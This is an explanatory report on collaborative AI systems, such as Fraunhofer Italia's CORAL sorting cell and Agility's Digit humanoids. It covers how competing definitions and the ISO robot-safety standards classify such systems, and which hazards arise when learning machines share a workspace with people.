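# Collaborative AI systems: what they are and how to judge whether they are safe beside people

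## What a collaborative AI system is, with examples

A collaborative AI system is a machine that relies on machine learning and works with people in a shared physical space towards a common goal. Most examples are robots, such as an arm that sorts parts next to a factory worker. Factories have traditionally relied largely on fences to protect people from robots, because a robot that moves wrongly inside an empty cage can damage only equipment. Without the fence, someone has to show by other means that the machine will not injure people beside it. That is harder when part of the machine's behaviour comes from training examples rather than a programmer's instructions.

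### The sorting cell

Fraunhofer Italia, an applied research institute in Bolzano, built a small system of this kind in its ARENA laboratory and later named it CORAL. A robot arm sorts objects from a conveyor belt with the help of a worker. According to Fraunhofer Italia's *CORAL*, the robot is meant to learn new sorting tasks by imitating the worker, so that nobody has to reprogram it. The fullest description is in Rimawi's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which used the system as its test case.

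In each cycle, a camera above the belt photographs an object. Software cuts the object out of the background and turns the image into a colour histogram, a tally of how much of each colour it contains. A classifier uses the histogram to assign probabilities, which add up to one, to three boxes: red, green and blue. If the largest probability reaches a fixed threshold, the control software has the arm put the object in that box. Otherwise, the system prompts the worker, who puts the object in a box by hand. A depth camera follows the worker's movements, and tracking software passes the chosen box to the classifier as the correct answer. The classifier then adjusts to that single example. Updating a model during operation, one new example at a time, is called online learning.

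Rimawi sets the threshold K by a formula in which n is the number of boxes:

K = 1/n + 0.5 × 10^−(⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1)

With three boxes, the first term is 0.33 and the second is 0.05, so K is about 0.38. *CAIS-DMA* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the cell, used 0.4. Both values are low, since guessing among three boxes would be right a third of the time. The arm can therefore set off for the red box even when the classifier gives red less than a 50% probability. Rimawi chose the formula to keep the cell from stalling when two boxes score almost the same, which is a reasonable aim for a sorting demonstrator but is unrelated to preventing injury.

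Suppose a lamp over the belt fails but everything else in the cell still works. Rimawi counts lamp failure among the likely threats to the cell because a dark image has a different histogram. A blue block arrives, and the classifier gives red a probability of 0.41. The worker sees that the block is blue and expects the arm to move to the blue box, so they are reaching across the red box to straighten its contents. The arm moves to the red box at its usual speed.

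The division of labour creates a second opportunity for contact. Rimawi places the cell at level 4 on a scale of human-robot collaboration that runs from 0, fully programmed, to 5, fully autonomous, because either the worker or the arm can place the object. Which of them does so depends on a probability that changes with every new example. A worker who has had to place the last five green blocks may well reach for the sixth just as the probability passes the threshold and the arm reaches for it too. Also, if the tracking software misreads which box the worker chose, the classifier learns a wrong answer, which may later cause a movement that nobody in the room can explain.

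If the robot arm worked behind a fence, the classifier would make the same errors at the same rate, but they would only put a few blocks in the wrong box. In a shared workspace, those errors could injure someone. Other problems exist with or without a fence. A worn brake is dangerous on any robot arm, and bad light can mislead any colour classifier. It is useful to separate the two kinds of problem because they have different remedies. Improving the classifier reduces the number of misplaced blocks, while slowing the arm protects a person's hand even when the classifier is wrong.

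The published work on CORAL contains little about injury so far. The experiments mostly measure how many objects the arm sorts without help and how much carbon dioxide the computing emits. Rimawi and colleagues list safety as future work. The thesis contains a risk assessment, but it comes from information security and rates each component for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The software that tracks the worker's body scores low, medium and medium, while the conveyor belt scores high on availability. Those ratings make sense if the goal is to keep the sorting running, but a ranking by possible harm to the worker could be quite different.

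### The definition and the name

CORAL meets all four parts of the definition. At least one component, the classifier, learned its behaviour through training. People take part in the work itself. They work within physical reach of the machine, which excludes chatbots and other software that acts only through a screen. The person and the machine also pursue the same goal, here a sorted stream of objects, so someone who merely walks past a robot is not collaborating with it.

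*Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) defines collaborative AI systems as those that work with people in a shared space toward a common goal. Rimawi and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the system also learns its actions from the people it works with. For the general idea, they cite a vision paper that Camilli, Felderer and colleagues presented at a requirements engineering conference in 2021. "Collaborative AI" had a wider meaning before that. AI4EU's *A simple guide to Collaborative AI*, published in 2020 for a European platform of AI resources, includes student assessment and crop management among its applications.

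The research papers shorten the term to CAIS, which also stands for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and for Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's proposal for how advanced AI might develop as a collection of separate services. Neither is about factory robots. Much of the relevant engineering literature uses the terms "cobots" or "human-robot collaboration" instead.

### Which systems really work without barriers

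In 2021 *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* reported that collaborative AI systems had made little impact at scale because much of the work of managing their risks had yet to be done. Robot arms that run without a fence are an established product, but many of them repeat a fixed program. Adding learned behaviour is newer, and CORAL, a system that does this, is a demonstrator.

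Sorting clothes is a similar task, but garments are harder to handle. Joanneum Research, an Austrian research organisation, is developing CoboSort, a robot assistant that recognises and grips returned or discarded garments, a job that is repetitive and tiring for people. The learned part of the system has to cope with soft objects that lie in a different heap every time. Fraunhofer Vision's *Automatic sorting of randomly arranged garments* describes a garment-sorting system in which workers improve the machine-learning models themselves, through an interface that requires no expertise in robotics, so they help shape what the machine does next, as people do in the Bolzano cell.

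Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by Agility Robotics of Salem, Oregon, is the best-documented case of a robot that looks collaborative but has so far worked apart from people. It is known for stacking plastic bins. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit is at nine customer facilities, including sites of the car-parts maker Schaeffler and the logistics company GXO, and has more than 65,000 hours of operation. But Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, written shortly before the company launched its newest model, states that every humanoid it had deployed worked behind physical barriers. People and robots at those sites move the same goods through the same building, but in separate workspaces.

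The barriers are also a commercial problem. In the Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass enclosure. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it built to work near people without such walls. The robot uses new sensors and AI algorithms to detect people nearby, and it stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. Lights or sounds warn bystanders before it moves. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a partner company, FORT Robotics, supplies a pendant that lets a manager halt a robot immediately. The article gives 2027 as the shipping date, so barrier-free work at customers' sites is still only planned.

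Agility's plan is also fairly modest in one respect, because its goal is what the company calls cooperative safety, meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. In the Bolzano cell, a person's hand and the robot's arm use the same boxes. But the plan is more ambitious than anything in Bolzano in its use of AI. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a learned model that controls the robot's whole body, so learning already helps to produce Digit's movements. In Digit 5, AI also helps to detect the people whom those movements could hurt. If the detector overlooks someone, that person loses a protection, whereas an error by CORAL's classifier can cause an unwelcome movement. Claims Journal also describes legged humanoids as less predictable than comparable machines on wheels, and a bigger risk near people.

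Agility expects to move first into restricted areas where trained staff work, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, then into places open to the public, and eventually into homes. It expects to need stronger evidence of safety at each stage, which seems right because a household with small children can't train everyone who enters, as a warehouse can. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity, standards or social questions. The review also found that key safety standards had not kept up with the technology.

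An assessor can learn little from closeness alone, as two more settings show. The da Vinci surgical robot works inside the patient's body, but a surgeon steers its instruments from a console, so assuring its safety has more to do with whether it transmits the surgeon's movements faithfully than with learned behaviour. On the International Space Station in 2018, the astronaut Alexander Gerst tried out CIMON, a floating assistant from Airbus and IBM that used learned speech recognition and shared the cabin with the crew, with no barrier between them. But CIMON weighed about five kilograms and moved on small fans, so it could do little damage even if its software was badly wrong.

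### The vocabulary of machine safety

Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. In the sorting cell, hazards include the moving arm and the gap between the gripper and the edge of a box, where a finger could get trapped. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Moving the boxes so that the worker rarely has to reach across the arm's path lowers the risk but leaves the hazard in place. A wrong classification can lead to contact between the arm and the worker's hand, but it is not a hazard in itself.

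A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes too close. Safety functions can be hard to design, as the history of Agility's walking robot Digit illustrates. Digit's third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but found that a communication fault could make the robot fall over, which was a new hazard. The company next put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that in this kind of stop, the motors keep their power while the machine slows down and lose it only afterwards. A well-braked arm on a workbench can usually lose power at once and stay where it is, but a walking robot can't, so cutting the power immediately is not always safe.

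ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, according to how rarely they may fail dangerously. Automation World reports that Digit's onboard controller provides functions at level d. That level allows, on average, less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. It would take too long to confirm that rate just by running the robots. Even if Agility's 65,000 hours had passed without a dangerous failure, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of failure-free hours, for 95 per cent confidence) would support only a claim of less than one failure in about 22,000 hours. Confirming level d would take about three million failure-free hours. Engineers therefore calculate the level from the failure rates of the parts, the amount of redundancy, and the system's ability to detect its own faults.

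A performance level applies to one function and does not certify the whole robot. Digit had an onboard safety controller but still worked behind barriers, because a reliable stop is of limited use if nothing triggers it when a person approaches. The performance level calculation also doesn't fit learned components very well, because it deals mainly with parts that break. When CORAL's classifier mistakes a dark blue block for a red one, the computer is working properly.

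The classifier in CORAL can't be tested like conventional code, which a tester can compare line by line with its requirements. The threshold can be tested that way. A probability of 0.37 must lead to a prompt for the worker and one of 0.39 to a movement of the arm, and a few tests settle whether it does. But the classifier's code is a general-purpose routine that would look the same if it were sorting apples. It sorts blocks because of numerical weights produced by the training examples, and no requirement specifies what a particular weight should be. The engineers can write down "put red objects in the red box", but they need a classifier because they have no complete rule for which histograms count as red under every lamp, for every material, with every shadow the worker's arm might throw. They can only try it on a sample of images and argue that the sample resembles what the cell will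 encounter in use. Online learning weakens even that argument, because the weights continue to change after the test.

The assessor is looking for assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements in its intended setting. A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a document that sets out the grounds for that confidence as a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For CORAL, the main claim might be that the arm will not injure the worker during sorting. Narrower claims, each with its own tests or calculations, would support it.

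Whoever writes that argument can claim either that the classifier seldom errs or that the arm cannot do serious harm even when the classifier errs. The first claim relies on test results that become a little more outdated with every update. The second relies on evidence about speed, force and distance, which engineers can measure. For a cell like CORAL, the second looks much easier to support. Digit 5 cannot rely on it entirely, because the robot must detect a person to keep its distance, and that detection depends partly on AI.

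## Deciding whether a system belongs to the class

Anyone judging a machine's safety must first decide what kind of machine it is, because that determines which evidence to collect. The sorting cell in Bolzano is easy to classify. Digit 5 is harder because it will share a floor with people but stay away from whatever they are handling. An ordinary arm that hands screws to a fitter is also harder, because it has no trained parts. The word "collaborative" helps little because researchers, aviation regulators and robot makers use it differently, and a supplier can honestly apply it to a machine that the buyer would classify differently.

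### The definitions

The working definition of a collaborative AI system, which requires a shared space, a common goal and learned components, comes from *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021). The learning condition covers robots that learn a task from demonstrations, but also those that use learning only to imitate a human sense, such as sight or the recognition of speech. One of the paper's examples is an arm that brakes when a neural network detects a person too close. Such an arm could belong to the class even if it did its job with a fixed program.

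Rimawi's thesis starts from cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control physical equipment. In human-centric cyber-physical systems, people take an active part in the work instead of merely operating the equipment. The thesis places collaborative AI systems in this group and keeps the narrower definition of Rimawi and colleagues, which requires such systems to learn from people. It concentrates on "online" systems, such as the sorting cell, which take in one example at each update. A system that takes in a few examples at each update is a few-shot learner and falls outside this subclass.

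The Bolzano group has not always required a system to learn from people. *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (Rimawi and Todescato, 2024) also allows a model that engineers train beforehand on historical data. This wording includes a robot with a frozen vision model, which the narrower wording excludes. The 2024 wording is more useful for safety, because a frozen model can fail to detect a hand just as a changing one can.

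Michael Felderer helped to write the 2021 definition, but his 2024 slides, *Risk-Driven Testing and Certification in Simulated Environments*, leave out the shared space. They describe machines that have human-like abilities, such as vision, and work with people towards common goals. The omission may only be for brevity, since the tests in the slides measure the smallest distance between a person and a robot arm, which matters only when the two share a space. Read literally, though, the wording also covers a rover on Mars that a team on Earth directs.

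The choice of definition affects who must be convinced and what they must be convinced of. For Adigun and colleagues, the developer must convince the operator, who has to rely on the machine's decisions with little or no feedback on how well the model performs in that factory. The developer must therefore show that a model error will not cause the arm to move harmfully, which takes evidence about the sensors, model, controller and arm together. Rimawi and Todescato write for the system's manager, who wants to know whether the machine will recover after a disturbance. They switched off the lamps above the conveyor belt and tracked the share of the last five objects that the arm had sorted alone. The arm recovered, but a person had to classify 44 of the 82 objects in the disrupted period. A manager can use that figure to plan staffing, but it doesn't measure the risk of the arm hitting a worker.

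Other authors drop the body altogether. Crowley, Coutaz and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, define collaboration as two or more agents working as partners towards a shared goal, and they divide it into five levels:

- Reactive collaboration, in which each partner senses the other's actions and responds at once, on the scale of human reflexes (80 to 300 milliseconds).
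- Situational collaboration, in which the partners share an awareness of what is around them.
- Operational collaboration, in which they plan tasks and divide the authority to carry them out.
- Praxical collaboration, in which they exchange know-how from training or experience.
- Creative collaboration, in which they solve a problem or make something new together.

The examples cover a wide range of systems. Creative collaboration includes R1, a program from the 1980s that helped salespeople configure computers. R1 had no body, and it worked from about 500 rules rather than from training. Reactive collaboration includes a robot that moves through a crowd. The robot calculates the time until it would hit a pedestrian by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which the gap is closing, then slows down or turns. The robot and the pedestrian share no task except avoiding a collision.

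*Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* (2024), a review of 91 articles, is stricter in one respect. It requires the human and the machine to depend on each other and interact, so two independent efforts towards the same goal do not count. But it does not require them to share a room. Machines can help people by monitoring them, strengthening them (as a powered exoskeleton does) or working next to them, and people can help machines by labelling data, demonstrating tasks or checking results. An office worker who labels pictures for a robot they will never meet therefore counts as a collaborator. The sorting cell also qualifies, since the arm relieves the worker of sorting and the worker's movements supply the labels. AI4EU's guide uses the term in the same broad sense.

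For software without a body, the person who needs assurance is usually the one who acts on its output. Crowley and colleagues therefore focus mostly on explanation and shared understanding. Physical measures such as stopping distance do not apply to a programming assistant. Data labelling is different because the labeller is in no danger, but a careless label may later endanger someone who works beside a robot trained on it.

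EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 covers human-AI cooperation (2A), in which the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and collaboration (2B), in which the person and the system pursue a shared goal. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which a person supervises from a distance or not at all. EASA explained when it published its guidance that Level 2 systems may take decisions automatically under human oversight, so the crew and the regulator need evidence that the oversight works. The levels don't depend on physical closeness, so a cockpit assistant could be classed as 2B even if it moves nothing near a person.

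Robot safety standards take almost the opposite approach, since they require a body but apply regardless of the goal or the learning. The main standard for robots in use, ISO 10218-2 (revised in 2025), uses the term "collaborative application". IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) quotes the definition, under which a collaborative application contains at least one collaborative task. A collaborative task is a part of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and an operator are in the same safeguarded space (the area that the protective measures cover). A fixed-program arm next to a worker with an unrelated job would qualify.

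| Term | Shared physical space | Common goal | Learned component | A case that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative AI system, 2021 wording | Required | Required | Required | An arm that brakes when a neural network sees a hand |
| Online collaborative AI system | Required | Required | Required, with one-example updates from people | The sorting cell |
| Collaborative AI system, 2024 wording without the space | Not mentioned | Required | Human-like abilities, such as vision | A rover on Mars with a team on Earth |
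| Collaborative AI, broad sense | Not required | Required | Not required | A rule-based program for configuring computers |
| Collaborative intelligence | Not required | Required, with mutual dependence | AI of some kind | An office worker labelling images |
| Aviation Level 2B | Not required | Required | Usual | A cockpit assistant |
| Collaborative application | Required | Not required | Not required | A fixed-program arm beside a worker with another job |

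### Why the standard dropped "collaborative robot"

According to slides from Safety Alliance BC, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 introduced the term "collaborative robot" for a robot designed to interact directly with a person in a defined workspace. The term was later the subtitle of a technical specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). The current edition of ISO 10218-2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), avoids it because "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated" as collaborative.

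The reasoning depends on how the standard divides up the equipment. A robot is the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. A robot system adds the gripper or other tool and its sensors. A robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery. Whether a person gets hurt depends on all of these. An arm with a foam gripper might push a hand aside harmlessly, but with a blade it would cut the hand at the same speed and force. SwRI's *Are cobots really safe and easy to use?* gives the example of an arm that limits its own force but is still not inherently safe because its gripper holds knives. The load matters too. The standard contrasts a small, hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues, which is harmless despite being bigger.

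Rosanne Jessop, who runs the Australian and New Zealand branch of the safety company Pilz, argues in Packaging News that a robot is the same machine whether or not it is fenced in, and that people go near it either way, if only to clean and maintain it. A member of the ISO committee writes in ELE Times that any robot, whether or not it is labelled a "cobot", can work in a collaborative application with the right external equipment, such as a laser scanner. A heavy conventional arm that slows down whenever a scanner detects someone may therefore be safer to work near than a small cobot with a sharp tool.

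The change also has a commercial reason, since a buyer who believes that a cobot is safe as sold may skip the risk assessment. John Jakomin, chief engineer of Slip Robotics, told Manufacturing Dive that the new wording was an "overdue correction". In *Are You Ready to Automate?*, ABB warns customers that they generally have to recertify a cobot when they use it in another application. The American version of the standard takes the same approach, as ANSI explains.

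On the committee's view, the manufacturer and the integrator have separate duties. Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that Part 1 of the standard covers the robot and mainly concerns its manufacturer, while Part 2 covers the application and concerns the integrator, who puts it together. A factory that buys an arm and a gripper and bolts them to a bench is an integrator and must meet Part 2, even if it doesn't realise this. So the manufacturer must give the integrator evidence that the robot's functions work, and the integrator must give the operators evidence that the finished installation is safe. Both parts apply only where the public has no routine access, so robots in homes, hospitals and the street need other standards.

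### What travels with the machine

The committee's argument is convincing about blades but less complete about trained models. Suppose a manufacturer ships 500 robots with the same person detector, and the detector tends to miss people who crouch. Replacing the blade with a foam gripper makes a miss less serious, but neither that nor moving the robot to another factory fixes the detector. Integrators are poorly placed to find the fault, because each sees one site and probably has no access to the training data.

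Updates make this worse because a manufacturer can send a new model to every robot overnight, altering 500 applications in which nobody has touched the tool, the layout or the task. Jasmeet Singh of Infosys told Manufacturing Dive that cobots can now recognise objects, adapt their plans and predict behaviour, and Freddy Kuo of Luminys added that every exchange of data for training or updates opens a possible security hole. A robot also keeps what it has learned on the job when it is moved. If a factory transferred CORAL's arm and classifier to a line where the boxes stood in a different order, the arm would start with behaviour learned from working with people on the old line.

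Under the standard, some relevant properties can belong to the robot, because the safety functions that make a collaborative application possible can be part of the robot, come from a separate protective device, or combine the two. IEEE's *Collaborative robots* agrees with the committee that collaboration depends on the whole application, but uses "cobot" only for arms whose control and sensing let them detect contact, limit their force and slow down as a person approaches. The term is convenient as long as nobody takes it as a safety rating.

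The committee has a good answer to the point about trained models, which is that a model's error rate depends on where it works. Adigun and colleagues list room brightness, background colour, contrast between the background and the operator, and camera position as things that can affect detection. They suggest that an engineer might have to consider anything from 100 to 10,000 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to full daylight. A detector that reliably finds workers in orange vests in a bright hall may miss one in grey overalls in a loading bay at dusk. Test results from the hall are poor evidence about the loading bay, even though the model is the same, so somebody still has to check the detector in the application.

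Both sides can be right, because a model takes its faults to each new site, but much of the evidence about its performance may not apply there. It would make sense to keep ISO's term for the use and to require separate evidence about the learned component. The supplier would state the conditions in which it tested the model, how often the model failed, and what each update changed. The integrator would show that the site falls within those conditions, and that the chosen tool and load cannot do serious harm even when the model is wrong. Adigun and colleagues noted in 2021 that the robot standards of the time did not specifically describe how to handle machine learning, so an integrator could not simply look up how to divide these responsibilities.

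The term "collaborative AI system" avoids the objection to "collaborative robot" only if the system includes the people, the task and the place. CORAL's arm and classifier are not collaborative when they are in storage. They would also stop being part of a collaborative AI system if Fraunhofer Italia fenced them off and had the worker label objects from a desk.

### Degrees of working together

People and robots can share a space but have very different working relationships. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) uses three categories from the researcher Linda Onnasch and colleagues. In coexistence, people and robots share a workspace but no task, as when a worker passes a mail robot in a corridor. In cooperation, they share a goal but do separate jobs, as when a robot lays out parts for someone who assembles them. In collaboration, they also divide the subtasks in time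 and space, and the typical example is lifting and positioning a heavy object together. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, adds responsive collaboration, in which the robot adjusts to the person's movements in real time. The federation reports that in most current cobot applications, people and robots coexist, working side by side but independently or in turn. Many machines sold as cobots would therefore fail the common-goal condition even if they had learned components.

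Agility Robotics uses a different distinction, which Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, explained at a trade show that Tech Briefs (2025) covered. Collaborative safety applies when a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time, while cooperative safety applies when they can be in the same place but do not touch the same things. If a person and a robot carry a table together, the robot can hurt the person through the table without touching them, so limits on its force are essential. If they only share the floor, the main task is to notice the person and stop in time.

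Cooperative safety is largely the easier standard for wheeled warehouse robots, which avoid touching anything and stop when someone comes too close. Wise pointed out that this principle does not carry over to humanoids, because their value lies in touching things. A humanoid has to distinguish the bin it should grasp from the forearm next to it, which requires better perception than avoiding every object does. In 2025 she said that no humanoid was yet cooperatively safe. Agility is trying to build one with Digit 5.

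"Cooperation" has three easily confused meanings. In EASA's guidance, a system cooperates when it helps with the user's own goal. In Onnasch's categories, cooperation means a shared goal and separate jobs. For Agility, it depends on distance and who touches what, so a robot could be cooperatively safe around people with whom it shares no goal. A buyer who finds the word in a specification should check which meaning the seller intends.

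The six-level scale on which Rimawi places the sorting cell at level 4 measures how much the machine decides. It does not account for distance or force, so an arm at level 0 that repeats one path all day can still break a wrist. A higher level also does not mean closer collaboration, since a fully autonomous machine may not need a partner. The level does indicate how well a worker can anticipate the machine. People can learn a fixed path within an hour or so, but at level 4 they cannot be sure whether they or the machine will pick up the next block.

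### A test, and some cases

The definitions suggest four questions, which an assessor can take in this order:

1. Do people share the space while the machine moves?
2. Do they share a task with it?
3. Does a learned component influence its motion?
4. Does a person's behaviour change the machine's behaviour?

A system belongs to the class if the answers to the questions about space, task and learning are all yes. Its behaviour affects how much testing it needs, but not whether it belongs to the class.

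The first test is whether people share the robot's space while it moves, because otherwise it cannot hit anyone. The test covers only normal work, since every robot has people near it during repairs. Some robots stop whenever a person enters and stay still until the person leaves. These installations fail the test, but they can count as collaborative applications under ISO's definition, which, as worded, does not require the robot to be moving. Their safety depends much more on the stop and on preventing a restart than on how the robot moves near people.

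The task matters for safety because it determines whether people can keep away. A factory can tell a passer-by to stay behind a yellow line, but not a worker whose job is to straighten the blocks in the boxes. Cooperation and collaboration, as Onnasch defines them, count as sharing a task, but coexistence does not.

A system can belong to the class even if learning affects the arm's movement only indirectly. A trained detector that only slows the arm down is enough to qualify a system, because the arm will not slow down when the detector fails, but a trained model that writes maintenance reports is not.

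A person can change the machine's behaviour immediately, for example by stepping closer so that it stops, or lastingly, by giving it an example to learn from. The tests have to cover the range of things that people might do, and if the machine learns, they also go out of date.

| System | Space shared in motion | Task shared | Learned component affects motion | Person changes its behaviour | Result |
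|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced robot | No | Sometimes, through a hatch | Sometimes | Only by opening the gate | Outside |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, at once | Outside |
| Delivery drone | Briefly, at the drop-off | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Usually outside |
| Pre-programmed cobot | Yes | Often | No | Usually only by making it slow or stop | Outside, but a collaborative application |
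| Sorting cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once and by teaching it | Inside |
| Humanoid that keeps its distance | Yes | Depends on the job | Yes | Yes, at once | Inside if its work feeds a person's |
| Chat assistant | No | Yes | No motion | Yes | Outside |

The self-driving car is the hardest system to exclude. It moves among people, relies on learned perception, and could kill someone. But pedestrians aren't working with it, and the passenger shares its destination without doing any of the driving. The car's developers have the same trouble detecting people as the makers of Digit 5, so an assessor can borrow methods from the car's developers. They have less trouble with reaching hands, or with partners who change their habits as they get used to the machine. Excluding the car is not a judgment about which machine is more dangerous.

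A delivery drone that leaves a parcel in an empty garden is outside the class. If it hovers while the customer unhooks the parcel, the two share a task for a few seconds. An assessor should treat those seconds as collaboration if the drone relies on a trained model to hold its position or detect the customer, and should treat the rest of the flight as an aviation matter.

Whether a humanoid that works at a distance from people belongs to the class depends on what it does with its bins. If it brings them to a packing station where someone empties them, it cooperates in Onnasch's sense and belongs to the class, even though the robot and the person never hold a bin at the same time. If it moves empty bins at one end of the hall while people load lorries at the other, they merely coexist. The robot could do both jobs in one shift with the same software. It would be wasteful and rather risky to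 demand good evidence about its person detector only for the packing station, because the detector has to work in both places. In this case, the test is more useful for identifying who will come within the robot's reach, and why, than for deciding how much evidence to require.

The pre-programmed cobot, which repeats one known path at one known speed, becomes a collaborative AI system if its owner adds a camera with a trained model that lets the arm run faster when nobody is near. The arm does the same job with the same gripper, workpieces and worker, but it can now run faster, and its speed depends on a model that can fail to detect someone.

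## Finding the hazards that a shared workspace creates

With that camera added, the cobot's arm can still strike someone and its gripper can still pinch a finger, but the assessor can no longer rely on some of the assumptions that keep such hazards manageable on an ordinary machine. Those assumptions are that people stay out of reach while the machine runs, that stopping it makes it safe, that its task is fixed, and that it will behave after approval as it did before. A shared workspace undermines some of them, and a learned component undermines others. A few problems appear only when a machine has both.

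### The assumptions that stop holding

Fences make encounters between people and robots rare, but they have never prevented all of them. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death in 1984 of an American die-casting worker who crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back end of the robot crushed him in a spot that he apparently thought was safe, three weeks after he had taken a one-week course in robotics. Suppose a fenced arm makes one wrong movement in 10,000, and someone is within reach during one movement in 1,000. If the two are independent, a wrong movement will coincide with a person's presence about once in ten million movements. If a worker is always within reach, it will happen once in 10,000. (This calculation overstates the fence's protection a little, since people often go inside because the machine has already gone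 wrong.) Sharing the space is enough to remove this protection, for a fixed-program arm as much as for one that learns.

Stopping a robot is also a less dependable safeguard when people are close. If the gripper has trapped a worker's hand against the edge of a box, an arm that stops and holds its position keeps the hand trapped. If a robot and a person are carrying a table and the robot stops suddenly, the person can be thrown off balance. Restarting is a hazard too, and neither problem requires a learned component. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) mentions a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. A fenced robot might restart a few times in a shift, usually after someone has checked that the cage is empty, but a robot that stops whenever a person approaches may restart hundreds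 of times with the person still nearby.

When a robot's task is fixed, an assessor can follow its path and list every point where it could trap a hand. People or machine learning can make the task too variable for this. A worker who holds out parts at different heights, or reaches in at different moments, varies the joint task even if the robot's program never changes. A robot that uses a trained vision model to pick parts out of a jumbled bin follows a new path each time, even when nobody is nearby. If that robot works beside a person, the assessor has to consider every path the model might produce. The new paths hardly matter for safety when the robot is behind a fence, because the assessor can treat the whole cage as dangerous.

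If a system keeps learning, tests done before approval no longer reliably show how it will behave afterwards. The sorting cell's classifier changes with each example, and a manufacturer can replace a detector overnight. Even a model that never changes may perform differently once the lamps age or the factory buys new overalls. Ordinary machines also wear, but mostly in known ways that an inspector can measure, whereas nobody can tell from a classifier's weights that it has become worse at recognising dark blue. People's behaviour changes too, whether or not the machine learns. Someone who has worked next to a reliable arm for six months will probably stand closer to it and watch it less than they did in the first week, when the assessor was there.

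When a system both shares a workspace and learns, those changes feed into each other. As the classifier in the sorting cell improves, it prompts the worker less often, so the worker gives it fewer examples and has less reason to watch the belt. If a lamp then fails and the classifier makes mistakes, the arm moves wrongly beside someone who has stopped expecting it to. A classifier that controls a caged arm can't have this effect on anyone, and an arm with a fixed program doesn't learn from the habits of the worker beside it. Combining sharing with learning also means that a wrong label can make the arm hit a worker's hand, and that people depend on trained detectors that can miss them. Some engineers answer that a separate safety function makes the AI's errors irrelevant, but that can only be true if the function doesn't rely on a learned detector.

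Most of the same assumptions also fail for self-driving cars. Nobody can fence off a city, stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, no two journeys are alike, and updates change how the car drives. This weakens any claim that collaborative AI systems are unique. But pedestrians share no task with a car, so its developers can treat any contact with them as a failure. In the sorting cell, the worker and the arm handle the same boxes, so a rule that always kept them a metre apart would end the collaboration. The assessor has to decide how close the arm may come to the worker and, in some applications, how hard it may touch them.

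### The ISO 12100 procedure

Engineers usually look for hazards with the method in ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. Mitsubishi Electric's *Melsec iQ-R Series*, a manual for industrial controllers, reproduces the standard's flow chart, in which the assessor sets the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates the risk from each, and evaluates whether that risk is low enough. If it isn't, the assessor reduces the risk and repeats the assessment.

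The limits define what the assessment covers. The contents of ISO's draft revision divide them into limits of use, space and time, plus a heading for any others. For the sorting cell, the limits of use might restrict it to red, green and blue blocks below a certain weight, handled by trained adults. The limits of space would include the arm's full reach and the room a worker needs to step back. The limits of time normally cover how long parts last and how often the machine is serviced. For a machine that learns, it would make sense to also limit how many updates the classifier may receive before someone tests it again.

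The assessor looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from installation to scrapping, because the people who clean and repair a robot come closer to it than its operators do. ANSI's guide to the standard says the search should be systematic and cover whatever is reasonably foreseeable. The draft revision has separate headings for how people interact with the machine, the states it can be in, and unintended behaviour or foreseeable misuse by the operator. The sorting cell's states include waiting for the worker, restarting after a stop, and running with a lamp out. They should also include the arm going to the wrong box while every part works properly, which a conventional checklist might miss.

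People create some hazards deliberately. Workers may cover a sensor because the arm keeps stopping, and an intruder in the control software could raise the arm's speed limit. Online learning also allows sabotage without computer skills, since anyone at the belt can teach the classifier to put blue blocks in the red box by putting them there. If the robot were fenced off, such tampering would mostly damage stock rather than injure people. The University of York project described in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Confident Safety Integration for Cobots* combined threat modelling with intrusion detection and continuous checks on who was operating the robot. One of the project's papers is about attackers who mimic a legitimate user's behaviour to get past such checks. DIN, the German standards body, lists new subclauses on cybersecurity and protection against corruption in the revision of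 ISO 12100.

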